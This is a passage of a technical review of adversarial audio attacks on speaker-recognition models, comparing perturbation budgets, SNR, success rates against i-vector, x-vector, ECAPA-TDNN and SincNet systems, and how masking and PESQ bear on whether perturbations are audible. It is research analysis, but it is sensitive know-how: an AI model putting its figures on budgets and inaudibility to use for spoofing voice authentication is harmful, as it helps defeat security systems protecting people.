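| 0.05 | 2.3 dB | 12.0 dB | 18 | 16.7 dB | 18 |

On the i-vector system, the SNR falls by 20.2 dB as ε rises from 0.001 to 0.01, almost exactly the 20 dB that the formula predicts. From 0.01 to 0.05 it should fall by another 14 dB, but it falls by only 4.2 dB because FAKEBOB succeeded and stopped long before it could use the whole budget. At 0.05, the attack needed 18 steps on average, each of at most 0.001, so it could not move a sample by more than 0.018. A perturbation within that limit has an SNR of at least about 11 dB, which is close to the reported 12.0 dB. On the GMM system, which took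 fewer steps to fool at most budgets, the SNR already departs from the prediction at 0.01.

Some of the reported SNRs are slightly below the floor in the table, so the speech must have had an RMS level below the assumed 0.065. If FAKEBOB used 72% of its budget here, as it did in the tests of Chen, Zhao and colleagues, the level was about 0.047, and the true floor at an ε of 0.002 was about 27.4 dB. The close match with the absolute values in the table is therefore partly a coincidence, because the table overestimates both the speech level and the size of the perturbation, and the two errors cancel out. The match with the predicted slope does not depend on the speech level.

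### The same budget on louder and quieter recordings

FGSM uses the whole budget, so its ε and SNR together imply the speech's RMS level. This is about 0.118 for both VoxCeleb results and about 0.063 for Jati and colleagues' LibriSpeech result. At an ε of 0.002, FGSM would have an SNR of about 35 dB on the VoxCeleb recordings and 30 dB on the LibriSpeech recordings. This difference comes entirely from the recording level, so it doesn't mean that one attack was subtler.

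Speech levels also vary within a corpus. At an ε of 0.002, the SNR floor is 20 dB for speech at a level of 0.02 and 40 dB for speech at 0.2. Chen and colleagues used FAKEBOB against an x-vector system at the same ε, and the average SNR was 30.1 dB in closed-set identification, 31.8 dB in verification and 32.0 dB in open-set identification. They started the closed-set attacks from recordings of one group of speakers and the other attacks from recordings of another group, and a difference between the groups may explain the small gap in SNR. The number of steps does not explain it. In verification, attacks between genders took three times as many steps as attacks within one gender (136 against 44) but had almost the same SNR (31.7 against 31.9 dB).

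Silence also lowers the SNR if the perturbation continues through it. Silence in half of a recording halves the average power of the speech over the whole file, but the average power of the perturbation stays the same. Cutting out the pauses would therefore raise the SNR by 3 dB without changing the perturbation in the speech itself.

One way to avoid these problems is to limit the SNR directly. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues made adversarial recordings at six values of ε, set a minimum SNR, and tested the original recording in place of any adversarial one that fell below it. This puts quiet and loud recordings under the same relative limit. An attacker could get a similar result by setting ε for each recording in proportion to its RMS level.

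### Decibels that measure different things

Chen and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both define SNR as a ratio of powers, as this section does, but the budget may still be unclear. Yao and colleagues give their main ε as 40 without a unit. If the unit is one 16-bit step, ε is about 0.0012 on the scale from -1 to 1, and FGSM should have an SNR of about 40 dB at the VoxCeleb level worked out above, but they report 30.1 dB. Either they used another scale or their recordings were about 10 dB quieter, so their figures are useful for comparing attacks but not for testing the formula.

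To convert the peak-based figure of Carlini and Wagner into an SNR, we need to know how far each signal's peak is above its own RMS level:

SNR = peak difference - (speech peak over speech RMS) + (perturbation peak over perturbation RMS)

In their first experiment, the speech peak is 31 dB above the perturbation peak for an average attack. Suppose the speech peaks at 0.5 and has an RMS level of 0.065, so that its peak is 17.7 dB above its RMS level. If the perturbation is at its cap at every sample, its peak equals its RMS level and the SNR is 13.3 dB. If the perturbation has the same peak-to-RMS ratio as the speech, the SNR is 31 dB. Their attack minimises total energy under a cap on the peak, so the perturbation is probably not at the cap everywhere, but we can't tell from the peak difference alone where in this range the SNR falls.

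Carlini and Wagner also say that 31 dB is roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The comparison is loose because such sound levels are averages over time, while their measure is a ratio of peaks.

A perturbation looks much smaller when a percentage compares powers, as FAKEBOB's 0.071% does, than when it compares amplitudes. The abstract of Carlini and Wagner's paper describes the attacked recordings as "over 99.9% similar" to the originals. A difference of 31 dB fits that description as a power ratio of 0.08%, but the perturbation's peak is 2.8% of the speech's peak.

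An average in decibels can hide a few strong perturbations. If one attacked recording has an SNR of 20 dB and another has 60 dB, the mean is 40 dB, which corresponds to a perturbation at 1% of the speech's RMS level. The perturbation in the first recording is at 10%. The range was similarly wide in Carlini and Wagner's first experiment, where the 95% interval ran from -15 to -45 dB. Over that interval, the perturbation's peak falls from 18% of the speech's peak to 0.6%.

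### A possible factor of two

In *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to produce the perturbation in a single pass, so the attacker needs no gradients after training. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who attacked i-vector systems.) They reported an average SNR of 57.2 dB for their main untargeted attack, against SincNet on the TIMIT corpus. This is one of the highest SNRs reported for an attack on a speaker model, but there is a problem with their formula.

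The paper prints the formula as

SNR = 10 log₁₀ [(σₛ² / σₑ²)]²

and defines σₛ² and σₑ² as the mean squares of the speech and of the perturbation. The ratio in the brackets is already a ratio of powers, so squaring it again doubles the number of decibels. If the reported results come from this formula, the SNR by the usual definition is 28.6 dB. The perturbation would then be at 3.7% of the speech's RMS level instead of 0.14%, or about as strong as FAKEBOB's. If the extra square is only a misprint, 57.2 dB is correct. Li and colleagues have released their code, and the line that calculates the SNR would settle the question.

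The paper's training setup also makes the lower figure, 28.6 dB, more plausible. Training penalizes only changes larger than 0.01. For speech with an RMS level of 0.065, an SNR of 57.2 dB means the perturbation has an RMS level of about 0.00009, roughly a hundredth of that threshold. At 28.6 dB, it would be about 0.0024. This argument is not conclusive, because another part of the training objective, which protects the phonemes, may also keep the perturbation small.

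The targeted attacks averaged only 3.48 on PESQ, an algorithm that estimates how listeners would rate the speech, with a maximum of 4.5. Their reported signal-to-noise ratio was 57.6 dB. In tests by Yao and colleagues, I-FGSM scored about 4.1 at only 36 to 37 dB. A perturbation that is 20 dB weaker should not normally sound worse, although the two groups used different recordings and different attacks.

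### Perturbations as small as rounding error

Rounding a waveform to 16-bit integers moves each sample by up to half a step. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, their RMS level is one step divided by √12, which is 0.29 steps or about 0.000009. Speech with an RMS level of 0.065 then has an SNR of 77 dB.

The infinity-norm Carlini-Wagner attack of Jati and colleagues has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 60 dB and an RMS level of about two quantization steps. Rounding error is 17 dB weaker, so most of the perturbation should survive being saved to a file. Their l2 attack, at 75 dB, has an RMS level of only 0.38 steps, barely more than the rounding error.

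If the original recording comes from a 16-bit file, every sample starts at a whole number of steps. Rounding then removes changes smaller than half a step and enlarges those slightly above half a step to a full step. If the perturbation values follow a bell curve with an RMS level of 0.38 steps, about 81% of the samples return to their original values and about 19% move by one step. The saved perturbation has an SNR of about 74 dB, so its total power is almost the same as before rounding, but it is a different signal.

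A rough calculation for a linear model and a perturbation proportional to the gradient suggests that the saved perturbation would keep about 88% of its effect on the score. The attack may still fail, because with a confidence margin of 0 even a small loss can return the model's decision to the correct speaker. The number of attacks that fail depends on the recording and the model, and testing the saved files is the only reliable way to measure it.

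The same limit applies to other claims of very high SNR. Changing every sample of this speech by one step gives an SNR of 66.6 dB, so a 16-bit file can reach 75 dB only if the attack leaves about six out of seven samples unchanged. If an SNR above that level was calculated before saving, the file may not be able to store the perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner found that minimal perturbations are fragile in speech-to-text as well. Adding a little random noise to each sample made their attacks fail, even when the noise was too weak to affect the transcription of ordinary recordings. They then built an adversarial recording that could withstand noise at -30 dB by aiming for higher confidence and including the noise in the optimisation, which made the perturbation about 10 dB stronger. Rounding error is far weaker than that noise, so a perturbation should need a smaller increase to survive rounding.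 Even with the full 10 dB, Jati and colleagues' l2 attack would have an SNR of about 65 dB, more than 20 dB above the floor for the smallest budget they gave to FGSM and PGD.

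## How large a budget is needed to change the system's answer?

For an attacker with full access to the model, a budget of 0.002 is nearly always enough, and some models fail at a quarter of that. The budget needed depends on the attack as much as on the model, because a failed attack shows only that one method found no suitable perturbation within the budget. A better method might find one, so a success rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. The results below are for sound files fed directly into the model the perturbation was made for.

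### Any wrong speaker

An attacker's easiest goal is to make the system name anyone but the true speaker. At an ε of 0.002, Jati and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their 251-speaker model from 94% to 25% with FGSM, to 2% with the infinity-norm Carlini-Wagner attack and to 0% with 100 steps of PGD. These are averages over ten runs. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations were about 30 dB weaker than PGD's, so most recordings need only a small fraction of that budget.

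A larger model was no safer. On the x-vector-style network, FGSM alone reduced accuracy from 87% to 3%.

PGD still reduced accuracy to 0% at an SNR of about 40 dB. Jati and colleagues do not state the budget next to this result, but it must be 0.0005, the smallest they tested, because all the larger budgets give a lower SNR. PGD therefore starts to fail on this model at some budget below 0.0005.

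### Why a larger single step may not help

As ε increased, the same undefended model's accuracy under FGSM rose at first and then levelled off, so a larger budget did not make the attack stronger. Jati and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain it.

A larger budget can't weaken the best possible attack, because every perturbation within a limit of 0.0005 is also within a limit of 0.002. But it can weaken FGSM, which always uses the whole budget. The longer step may overshoot and end where the loss is lower again.

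The logarithm in a log-Mel front end could make this worse in quiet passages. Suppose a faint component of the speech has an amplitude of 0.001 and the gradient points toward less energy there. Subtracting 0.0005 halves the amplitude and cuts the energy to a quarter. Subtracting 0.002 takes the amplitude to -0.001, which leaves the energy unchanged. Subtracting 0.005 takes it to -0.004, so the energy rises to 16 times the original instead of falling.

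Two other results fit this hypothesis. PGD, which recalculates the gradient at each step, did not lose strength as ε increased. On the models that Jati and colleagues had trained to resist attack, FGSM reduced accuracy further as ε grew. Such training may make the loss smoother, so that the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance. Measuring the loss at several points between the original recording and the FGSM result would test the hypothesis directly, but the paper does not do this.

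### One chosen speaker

The weakness of a single step is clearer in targeted attacks. *Symmetric Saliency-based Adversarial Attack To Speaker Identification* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) compared FGSM with ten steps of the basic iterative method (BIM, also called I-FGSM). Both were used to attack a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on VoxCeleb recordings. The closed-set system had 1,211 enrolled speakers and the open-set system had five. The target was a randomly chosen enrolled speaker.

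| ε | FGSM, closed-set | FGSM, open-set | BIM, closed-set | BIM, open-set | SNR, FGSM / BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.42% | 15.61% | 63.68% | 77.9% | 41 / 43 dB |
| 0.002 | 10.03% | 21.5% | 90.23% | 95.9% | 35 / 38 dB |
| 0.005 | 14.91% | 21.34% | 99.39% | 99.79% | 27 / 32 dB |
| 0.01 | 16.09% | 16.45% | not reported | not reported | 21 dB / not reported |

Without an attack, the system named the target in 0.09% of closed-set trials and 0.84% of open-set trials, so even the weakest FGSM attack had some effect. But increasing FGSM's budget tenfold only tripled its closed-set success. BIM with a budget of 0.001 succeeded four times as often as FGSM with a budget of 0.01, and its perturbation was 22 dB weaker.

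In open-set identification, FGSM did worse at 0.01 than at 0.005, perhaps again because of overshooting. A strong perturbation may also make the speech less similar to every enrolled voice, in which case the system rejects it. The paper does not report how many of the failures were rejections.

The closed-set attacks were harder at nearly every budget, although open-set identification is normally harder to attack. However, the two systems differed in more than the threshold. The closed-set system had far more speakers who could outscore the target, including the person talking, while the open-set attacks started from recordings of people who were not enrolled.

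### What the target, the steps and the threshold change

Experiments on ECAPA-TDNN separate some of these factors. In *AS2T*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), largely the same group that wrote FAKEBOB, used the same ten enrolled speakers for closed-set and open-set identification. They varied who was talking and whom the attacker wanted to imitate. Without an attack, the model identified 99.9% of recordings correctly.

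Both attacks used an ε of 0.002. FGSM applied it in one step, while PGD took between two and five steps of 0.0004. If PGD starts from the original recording, as the paper's description implies, two steps can change a sample by at most 0.0008, and three by at most 0.0012. The table gives the highest success rate among the loss functions tested.

| Attack on ECAPA-TDNN | FGSM, up to 0.002 | PGD, 2 steps, up to 0.0008 | PGD, 3 steps, up to 0.0012 | PGD, 5 steps, up to 0.002 |
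|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set, enrolled speaker to any other | 39.1% | 90.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Closed-set, enrolled speaker to a random target | 23.3% | 81.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Closed-set, enrolled speaker to the least similar target | 4.9% | 75.2% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Closed-set, stranger to a random target | 81.6% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Open-set, enrolled speaker to a random target | 9.7% | 67.9% | 92.7% | 100% |
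| Open-set, stranger to a random target | 34.3% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Open-set, stranger to any enrolled speaker | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Verification, stranger to the enrolled speaker | 56.9% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |

Two small steps succeeded more often than one large step in every row, although they can change the waveform by less than half as much. With three steps, every attack in the table succeeded more than 92% of the time. For speech with an RMS level of 0.065, a perturbation limit of 0.0012 guarantees an SNR of at least 34.7 dB.

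The choice of target matters most when the attack is weak. FGSM, which takes a single step, got the closed-set system to name any wrong speaker eight times as often as it got the system to name the speaker least similar to the true one. After five steps, the two success rates were almost equal.

The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the system's answer, so its results show how much more perturbation a harder target needs. In closed-set identification it succeeded on every recording, with an average SNR of 50.5 dB when any wrong speaker counted as success, 47.0 dB for a random target and 44.5 dB for the least similar speaker. The hardest target therefore required a perturbation with about twice the RMS level of the easiest.

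Attacks were easier when they started from a stranger's voice than from an enrolled speaker's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the gap between scores. An enrolled speaker's recording scores far higher for that speaker than for anyone else, and the target's score has to overtake that. A stranger's recording gets similar scores for every enrolled speaker, so a small change can give the target the highest score.

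The acceptance threshold explains why the same attack does worse in open-set identification. With FGSM, a stranger passed as a random target 81.6% of the time in the closed-set task but only 34.3% in the open-set task. Two PGD steps succeeded 43.8% of the time in the open-set task when the loss only compared the target's score with the other speakers' scores, and the system rejected all the other recordings. Adding the threshold to the loss raised success to 92.9%.

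These tests kept the group size at ten, so the effect of the number of enrolled speakers is harder to isolate. Adding speakers should make targeted attacks harder, because the target must outscore more people, and untargeted attacks easier, because more wrong answers are close by. The difference between the two ResNet systems is consistent with the prediction for targeted attacks, but it could also come from differences in who was speaking.

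ECAPA-TDNN is still in common use, but we can't tell from these 2022 tests how large a budget an attacker would need against a newer system, such as one that connects a self-supervised waveform encoder like WavLM to a language model.

### When the attacker sees only scores

FAKEBOB estimates the gradient from the system's scores, so it may need a larger budget than a white-box attack. In closed-set identification with five enrolled speakers, Chen and colleagues reached a targeted success rate of 100% on both their i-vector and GMM systems at every ε from 0.003 to 0.05. The rate was 99% on both systems at 0.002, but at 0.001 it fell to 41% on the i-vector system and 87% on the GMM system.

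Each rate appears to be based on about 100 recordings, so 99% means one failure. With a different sample, the 41% could plausibly have been between about 31% and 51%. The drop below 0.002 on the i-vector system is too large to be chance.

It is less clear that a budget of 0.001 is too small for that system. FAKEBOB stopped unsuccessful attacks after 1,000 steps, and its successful ones at this budget seem to have taken 276 on average, so more steps alone might not have made many of the failed attacks succeed. But its gradient estimates are poor, and an attacker with the true gradient might have succeeded with the same budget. A white-box attack on the same i-vector system would settle this.

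At a perturbation budget of 0.002, raising the acceptance threshold made the FAKEBOB attack take longer but did not stop it from succeeding. Chen and colleagues first set the i-vector system's threshold at 1.45, which accepted roughly one stranger in ten. When they raised it to 1.75, where false acceptances and false rejections were both 2.2%, FAKEBOB still succeeded 99% of the time. The average number of steps rose from 84 to 120 in verification and from 86 to 125 in open-set identification.

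On the i-vector system too, attacks between genders took more steps than attacks within one gender (146 against 92 in closed-set identification), but 98% of them still succeeded.

FAKEBOB also succeeded on every recording in all three tasks against an x-vector system at the same ε, so the i-vector system was not unusually vulnerable. The attack also had a 100% success rate against Talentedsoft, a commercial service that returned scores, after an average of 2,500 queries per recording.

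### Models that read the samples directly

The main attacks on SincNet train a second network to produce perturbations. The training loss keeps these perturbations small but sets no fixed limit ε on any sample.

Li and colleagues' attacker network has five convolutional layers. Apart from an overall scaling of the input, each sample of its output depends on only 23 samples of speech, or 1.4 milliseconds. That is shorter than one cycle of vocal pitch, so the network can't adapt its perturbation to the speaker's pitch or to whole sounds.

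Three terms make up the training loss:

- The speaker term is the gap between the true speaker's score and the highest other score, and it drops to zero once the model is wrong. Li and colleagues take the scores before SincNet converts them into probabilities, because a confident model's probabilities hardly react to small changes and give almost no gradient.
- The phoneme term compares the original and altered speech using a separate network that recognises phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. It grows as that network's probabilities for the two recordings diverge.
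- The size term penalises large changes to the samples.

Li and colleagues varied the weights of the last two terms in untargeted attacks on 462 TIMIT speakers. Without an attack, SincNet misidentified 1.52% of the sentences.

| Phoneme weight | Size weight | Sentences misidentified | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.7% | 1.09 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 96.5% | 3.72 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 86.7% | 3.61 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.2% | 4.20 |
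| 5 | 1,000 | 93.9% | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 90.5% | 4.28 |

Doubling the weight on perturbation size made the attack weaker without improving the predicted quality. Adding a small phoneme term improved both the success rate and the predicted quality. An extra constraint can't raise the best achievable success rate, so the term probably made training easier, unless the improvement is just variation between training runs. Larger phoneme weights raised quality slightly but lowered the success rate. The perturbations covered the whole frequency range, with the most energy between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz.

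The reported SNR for the 99.2% attack is 57.2 dB, which may be twice the true figure because the paper's formula squares the ratio.

Targeted attacks were less reliable. Li and colleagues picked five of the 462 speakers as targets, and success ranged from 57.6% to 91.4%, averaging 72.1%. With so few targets tested, the average for all speakers could be quite different. On an ordinary processor, the trained network produced the perturbation in about 4% of the recording's duration.

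Wang, Li and colleagues later attacked the released SincNet model in *Self-attention is What You Need to Fool a Speaker Recognition System*, using a larger generator whose self-attention layers relate distant parts of the recording to each other. Untargeted attacks succeeded 99.83% of the time at an SNR of 36.71 dB and 95.90% of the time at 41.30 dB. This paper uses the standard SNR formula, and its results are better evidence that SincNet fails at a high SNR, but they don't show the largest change to any sample.

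Trained generators can also produce reliable targeted attacks, at least on other models. Yao and colleagues built one for their ResNet-34 that learns which samples matter most to the model's decision. It succeeded in 97.3% of closed-set attacks and 98.0% of open-set attacks, both at about 39 dB. They list these results under an ε of 0.05, but ε here is a factor that scales the generator's output, and most of the changes to the waveform must be far smaller than 0.05.

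### One perturbation for many utterances

A universal perturbation is a single signal that works on many recordings, including ones the attacker has not heard. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020) made one for each of 109 speakers enrolled in an x-vector system in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*. Each perturbation was about a second long and was repeated to match the length of the recording. They trained it on one utterance at a time, skipping the update if the system already classified the utterance as the target speaker.

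| ε | Average targeted success | Least successful target | Most successful target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83.82% | 53.32% | 95.48% |
| 0.03 | 98.40% | 95.31% | 99.91% |
| 0.05 | 99.95% | 98.47% | 100% |

These budgets are 5 to 25 times the 0.002 that was enough for most of the attacks above. Xie and colleagues report "noise levels" from -34 dB at the smallest budget to -19 dB at the largest, but these figures compare peak amplitudes, as Carlini and Wagner's do. The paper does not report an SNR. For speech with an RMS level of 0.065, the SNR could be as low as 16.3 dB at an ε of 0.01 and 2.3 dB at 0.05.

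A universal perturbation should need more power than one made for a single recording, because it can only exploit what the utterances have in common. FGSM and PGD can set the perturbation's sign at every sample to suit one utterance, and the best signs differ between utterances.

The ResNet-34 results, which compare both kinds of attack on the same model, support this. In closed-set identification, a universal perturbation reached the target 65.6% of the time at 38.6 dB, compared with 90.2% for BIM at 38.5 dB. In open-set identification, the universal perturbation was almost 5 dB stronger than BIM's at an ε of 0.002 but succeeded only 56.0% of the time, compared with 95.9% for BIM.

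SincNet seems to be more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues cite a success rate of 97.50% at an SNR of 44.13 dB for universal perturbations from the group that built the first SincNet attacker network. But if that group calculated SNR with the same formula as before, the true value would be about 22 dB. The attack was also untargeted, so it had an easier goal than the attacks on the x-vector and ResNet systems.

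The larger perturbation makes the attack faster. Xie and colleagues needed 0.015 seconds to apply a precomputed universal perturbation, compared with at least 15 seconds to compute a new one for a single recording. They describe this as a hundredfold speedup, but by their own figures it is at least a thousandfold.

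## Why can two perturbations with the same SNR sound different?

The SNR depends on a perturbation's total power, summed over all frequencies and the whole recording. Whether people hear the perturbation depends on the speech present at the same moment and in the same frequency region, which may mask it in some places and leave it audible in others. Two perturbations with the same total power can therefore differ greatly in how audible they are.

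### The faintest audible sound

Sound pressure level (SPL) measures the strength of a sound in the air, in decibels relative to 20 micropascals. At 1,000 Hz, 0 dB SPL is close to the faintest tone that a young person with normal hearing can detect. *Psychoacoustics*, a handbook chapter by Moore, defines the absolute threshold as the level at which a person detects a sound with a set probability when no other sound is present. This probability is typically 75% in a test where guessing gives 50%. Detection becomes gradually more likely as the level rises, so no single level separates audible sounds from inaudible ones.

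The threshold depends strongly on frequency. For sound arriving from the front, the average threshold is lowest at around 3,000 to 4,000 Hz, where it is a few decibels below 0 dB SPL, because the outer ear and ear canal resonate there and raise the level at the eardrum by up to about 15 dB. It then rises to a peak a little above 10 dB SPL at around 8,000 to 9,000 Hz. An average listener can therefore hear a tone at 5 dB SPL at 3,500 Hz but not at 8,000 Hz.

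These thresholds are averages for young listeners. A person's threshold at some frequency can be 20 dB above or below the mean and still count as normal, and age reduces sensitivity to high frequencies much more than to low ones. For sounds shorter than about 200 milliseconds, each halving of the duration raises the threshold by about 3 dB, so a hiss that fills a 50-millisecond gap between two words has to be about 6 dB stronger to be heard than one that lasts 200 milliseconds.

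### How one sound hides another

The inner ear behaves like a bank of overlapping band-pass filters. To detect a faint sound, a listener relies on the filter centred near its frequency, and only the other sound that passes through the same filter interferes. The width of these filters, also called critical bands, increases with frequency. *Psychoacoustics* gives it as an equivalent rectangular bandwidth (ERB), the width of a rectangular filter that has the same peak and passes the same power of white noise:

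ERB = 24.7 × (0.00437F + 1)

where F is the centre frequency and both are in hertz. The result is about 133 Hz at 1,000 Hz, 400 Hz at 3,500 Hz and 830 Hz at 7,500 Hz.

Masking is the rise in one sound's detection threshold caused by another sound. When the two occur together, the listener detects the weaker one once it reaches a roughly constant ratio to the stronger one at the output of an auditory filter. A perturbation's audibility therefore depends on its level relative to the speech in each filter, which the overall SNR doesn't measure. Some masking also spreads to other filters, further upwards in frequency than downwards, especially when the masking sound is loud. A loud vowel therefore hides more of a perturbation above its strongest frequencies than below them.

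The necessary ratio also depends on the type of masking sound. *The relationship between the difference limen (DL) in intensity* (Sydorenko and Allen, 1994) cites several studies in which the masked threshold was as much as 20 dB higher under a narrow band of noise than under an equally intense tone. A noisy consonant such as "s" should therefore mask a perturbation better than the steady harmonics of a vowel, if both have the same level in the relevant filter.

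Masking continues briefly after a sound stops. This forward masking disappears within 100 to 200 milliseconds, however strong it was at first, and making the masker 10 dB louder may add only 3 dB of masking. A sound that comes just before the masker is masked even less, and practised listeners often show little or no masking in that case. In a one-second pause, speech can therefore mask the perturbation for at most the first fifth of a second, and hardly at all just before the next word.

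### Music at 13.6 dB

A demonstration at the Audio Engineering Society's convention in October 1993 showed how much the placement of noise affects its audibility. Harley, who was in the audience, describes it in *Robert Harley on Noise/Mask Ratios*. The presenters played a short piece of music and then two degraded versions, each with an SNR of 13.6 dB, which means the noise had 21% of the music's RMS level. In one version the noise was constant and spread evenly over all frequencies, and the music sounded grossly distorted. In the other, the noise followed the changing spectrum and loudness of the music, and Harley found it virtually inaudible.

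Slaney (2025), in *13dB Miracle*, credits the demonstration to James Johnston and Karlheinz Brandenburg, who made it to show the power of masking for audio compression. Compression systems such as MP3 are designed to introduce errors that stay below the masking threshold. notebook.community's *The Simulated 13dB Miracle* describes how to repeat the comparison with any recording by compressing it, subtracting the original to isolate the coding error, and adding white noise of the same power to the original. Its example is a saxophone recording compressed to 64 kilobits per second.

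The 1993 presenters also used a meter that compared the noise with the masking threshold in 27 frequency bands, many times a second. According to Harley, it showed the constant noise well above the threshold and the shaped noise below it. This is one reporter's account of a public demonstration with music, not a controlled listening test with speech. It still rules out any fixed SNR as a general boundary between audible and inaudible noise.

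An adversarial perturbation at 30 dB SNR is about 16 dB weaker, relative to the signal, than the noise in the demonstration. But FGSM and PGD don't shape their perturbations to follow the speech, so these perturbations are more like the constant noise than the shaped noise.

### A worked example: speech at 65 dB SPL

The levels in this example are calculated. Suppose a listener hears the speech in a recording at 65 dB SPL, a normal conversational level, and the SNR is 30 dB. The perturbation then arrives at 35 dB SPL. If its power is spread evenly from 0 to 8,000 Hz, each 1 Hz band has a level of 35 - 10 log₁₀ 8,000, or about -4 dB. The 133 Hz filter at 1,000 Hz collects 133 of these bands, which raises the level by 21 dB to 17 dB SPL.

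The table repeats this for four filters and compares the results with approximate average thresholds. The speech levels in the last column are invented, but they fall towards high frequencies, as a vowel's do.

| Centre of the filter | Perturbation in the filter | Threshold in quiet | Speech in the filter during a vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 15 dB | 4 dB | 58 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 17 dB | 2 dB | 52 dB |
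| 3,500 Hz | 22 dB | -5 dB | 38 dB |
| 7,500 Hz | 25 dB | 10 dB | 20 dB |

During the vowel, the speech is 35 dB or more above the perturbation at 500 and 1,000 Hz and almost certainly hides it. At 3,500 Hz the difference is 16 dB, and whether the speech hides the perturbation depends on how tonal the speech is there. At 7,500 Hz the perturbation is stronger than the speech, so the listener may notice a faint hiss over the vowel. An "s" has much more energy at high frequencies and would probably hide the hiss.

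Once the speaker pauses and forward masking has faded, only the threshold in quiet determines whether the perturbation is audible. The perturbation exceeds that threshold in all four filters, by 11 to 27 dB. In a silent room, this listener would hear a hiss during the pauses even if the speech masked it completely the rest of the time.

Playback volume changes the result for pauses much more than for speech. Turning the volume down by 20 dB lowers the speech and the perturbation equally, so the ratio between them stays the same in every filter. But the perturbation is then below the threshold in three of the four filters and only 7 dB above it at 3,500 Hz. Turning the volume up by 10 dB instead makes the perturbation 10 dB more prominent in every pause. So a claim that a perturbation is inaudible is incomplete without the playback level.

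Room noise makes a perturbation harder to hear. HyperPhysics' *Masking* gives the rule of thumb that if white noise becomes 10 dB louder, every other sound has to become 10 dB louder to remain audible. If the room noise is 45 dB SPL and has the same flat spectrum as the perturbation, the perturbation raises the total noise level by only 0.4 dB, which most people would miss. With room noise at 35 dB SPL, the increase is 3 dB, and an attentive listener could notice the hiss start and stop with the recording. Noise in real rooms tends to be stronger at low frequencies, because of traffic and ventilation, so it masks less at 3,500 Hz than its overall level suggests.

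Headphones can remove this protection. A closed pair that reduces outside noise by 20 dB would lower the room noise from 45 dB to 25 dB, which is 10 dB below the perturbation. Listening with both ears instead of one also lowers the threshold by about 2 dB. Someone who checks a recording over good headphones in a quiet office is therefore much more likely to notice an attack than someone who hears it from a phone in a café.

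Noise in the recording can also hide a perturbation. Unlike noise in the listener's room, it gets louder and quieter with the playback volume, so its ratio to the perturbation stays the same. Clean corpora of read speech contain little of this noise.

### What an average over the recording hides

The SNR of a whole recording depends mostly on its loudest parts. The table shows two perturbations with the same total power, each added to an invented three-second recording. The recording has one second of loud vowels, one second of faint consonants and a one-second pause with slight background noise. The first perturbation has a constant level, and the second is always a fixed fraction of the recording's level at that moment.

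| | Recording, RMS level | Constant perturbation | SNR | Proportional perturbation | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud vowels | 0.1 | 0.002 | 34 dB | 0.0034 | 29 dB |
| Faint consonants | 0.01 | 0.002 | 14 dB | 0.00034 | 29 dB |
| Pause | 0.0005 | 0.002 | -12 dB | 0.000017 | 29 dB |
| Whole recording | 0.058 | 0.002 | 29 dB | 0.002 | 29 dB |

The two perturbations have the same SNR, but their levels differ by 41 dB during the pause, where the one proportional to the signal is smaller than one quantization step of a 16-bit file.

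An infinity-norm budget of 0.002 would allow the constant perturbation but rule out the proportional one, which has an RMS level of 0.0034 in the vowels, even though the proportional one would be harder to hear.

Segmental SNR reveals the difference. It divides the recording into M short frames, calculates the SNR of each, and averages the results:

segmental SNR = (1/M) · Σ 10 log₁₀ (speech power in frame m / perturbation power in frame m)

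If each of the three seconds is treated as a frame, the constant perturbation has a segmental SNR of 12 dB and the proportional one has 29 dB. In practice, frames last a few tens of milliseconds, and researchers usually limit each frame's SNR because a completely silent frame would give minus infinity. Segmental SNR accounts for timing but still ignores frequency and the threshold in quiet. Jati and colleagues report the mean SNR of their adversarial recordings, from which readers can't tell how strong the perturbation is in the pauses.

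### What PESQ computes

Some papers supplement the SNR with PESQ, which estimates how listeners would rate a degraded recording by comparing it with the original. The International Telecommunication Union published PESQ as a telephone standard, *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001).

PESQ first brings both recordings to a standard listening level, filters them to imitate a telephone handset, and aligns them in time. A model of hearing then converts each short frame into loudness values for a series of frequency bands. The algorithm compares these values between the two recordings, ignores the smallest differences as a simple allowance for masking, and penalises added sound more heavily than missing sound. The score starts at 4.5 and falls as the differences accumulate, to a minimum of -0.5.

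A 1% change in volume or a delay of one sample hardly affects a PESQ score, though either can exceed an infinity-norm budget. But because PESQ uses a standard listening level, the score doesn't reflect how a perturbation sounds at a higher volume.

The original PESQ is narrowband. According to the ITU's *Wideband extension to Recommendation P.862 for the assessment of wideband telephone networks*, it assumes a handset that strongly attenuates everything below 300 Hz and above 3,100 Hz. The extension assumes headphones instead, is mainly for audio systems that carry 50 to 7,000 Hz, and converts the score to a different scale, which runs from about 1 to 4.6. If a perturbation has a flat spectrum up to 8,000 Hz, only 35% of its power falls between 300 and 3,100 Hz, so narrowband PESQ leaves most of it out of the score.

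PESQ scores also depend on the version of the software. The ITU's *P.862 (2001) Cor.2*, a correction from 2018, reports that wideband PESQ had underestimated listeners' ratings by an average of 0.8 points, on a scale less than four points long, because it passed the audio to its loudness model at the wrong level. In January 2024 the ITU withdrew every form of PESQ as out of date and referred users to a successor, P.863.

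### PESQ scores for attacks on speaker models

Jati and colleagues tested three infinity-norm attacks, and all three scored above 4 at an ε of 0.0005. The scores fell as ε increased, more slowly for Carlini-Wagner than for FGSM and PGD. The l2 version of Carlini-Wagner scored about 4.4, close to the maximum, at every confidence margin.

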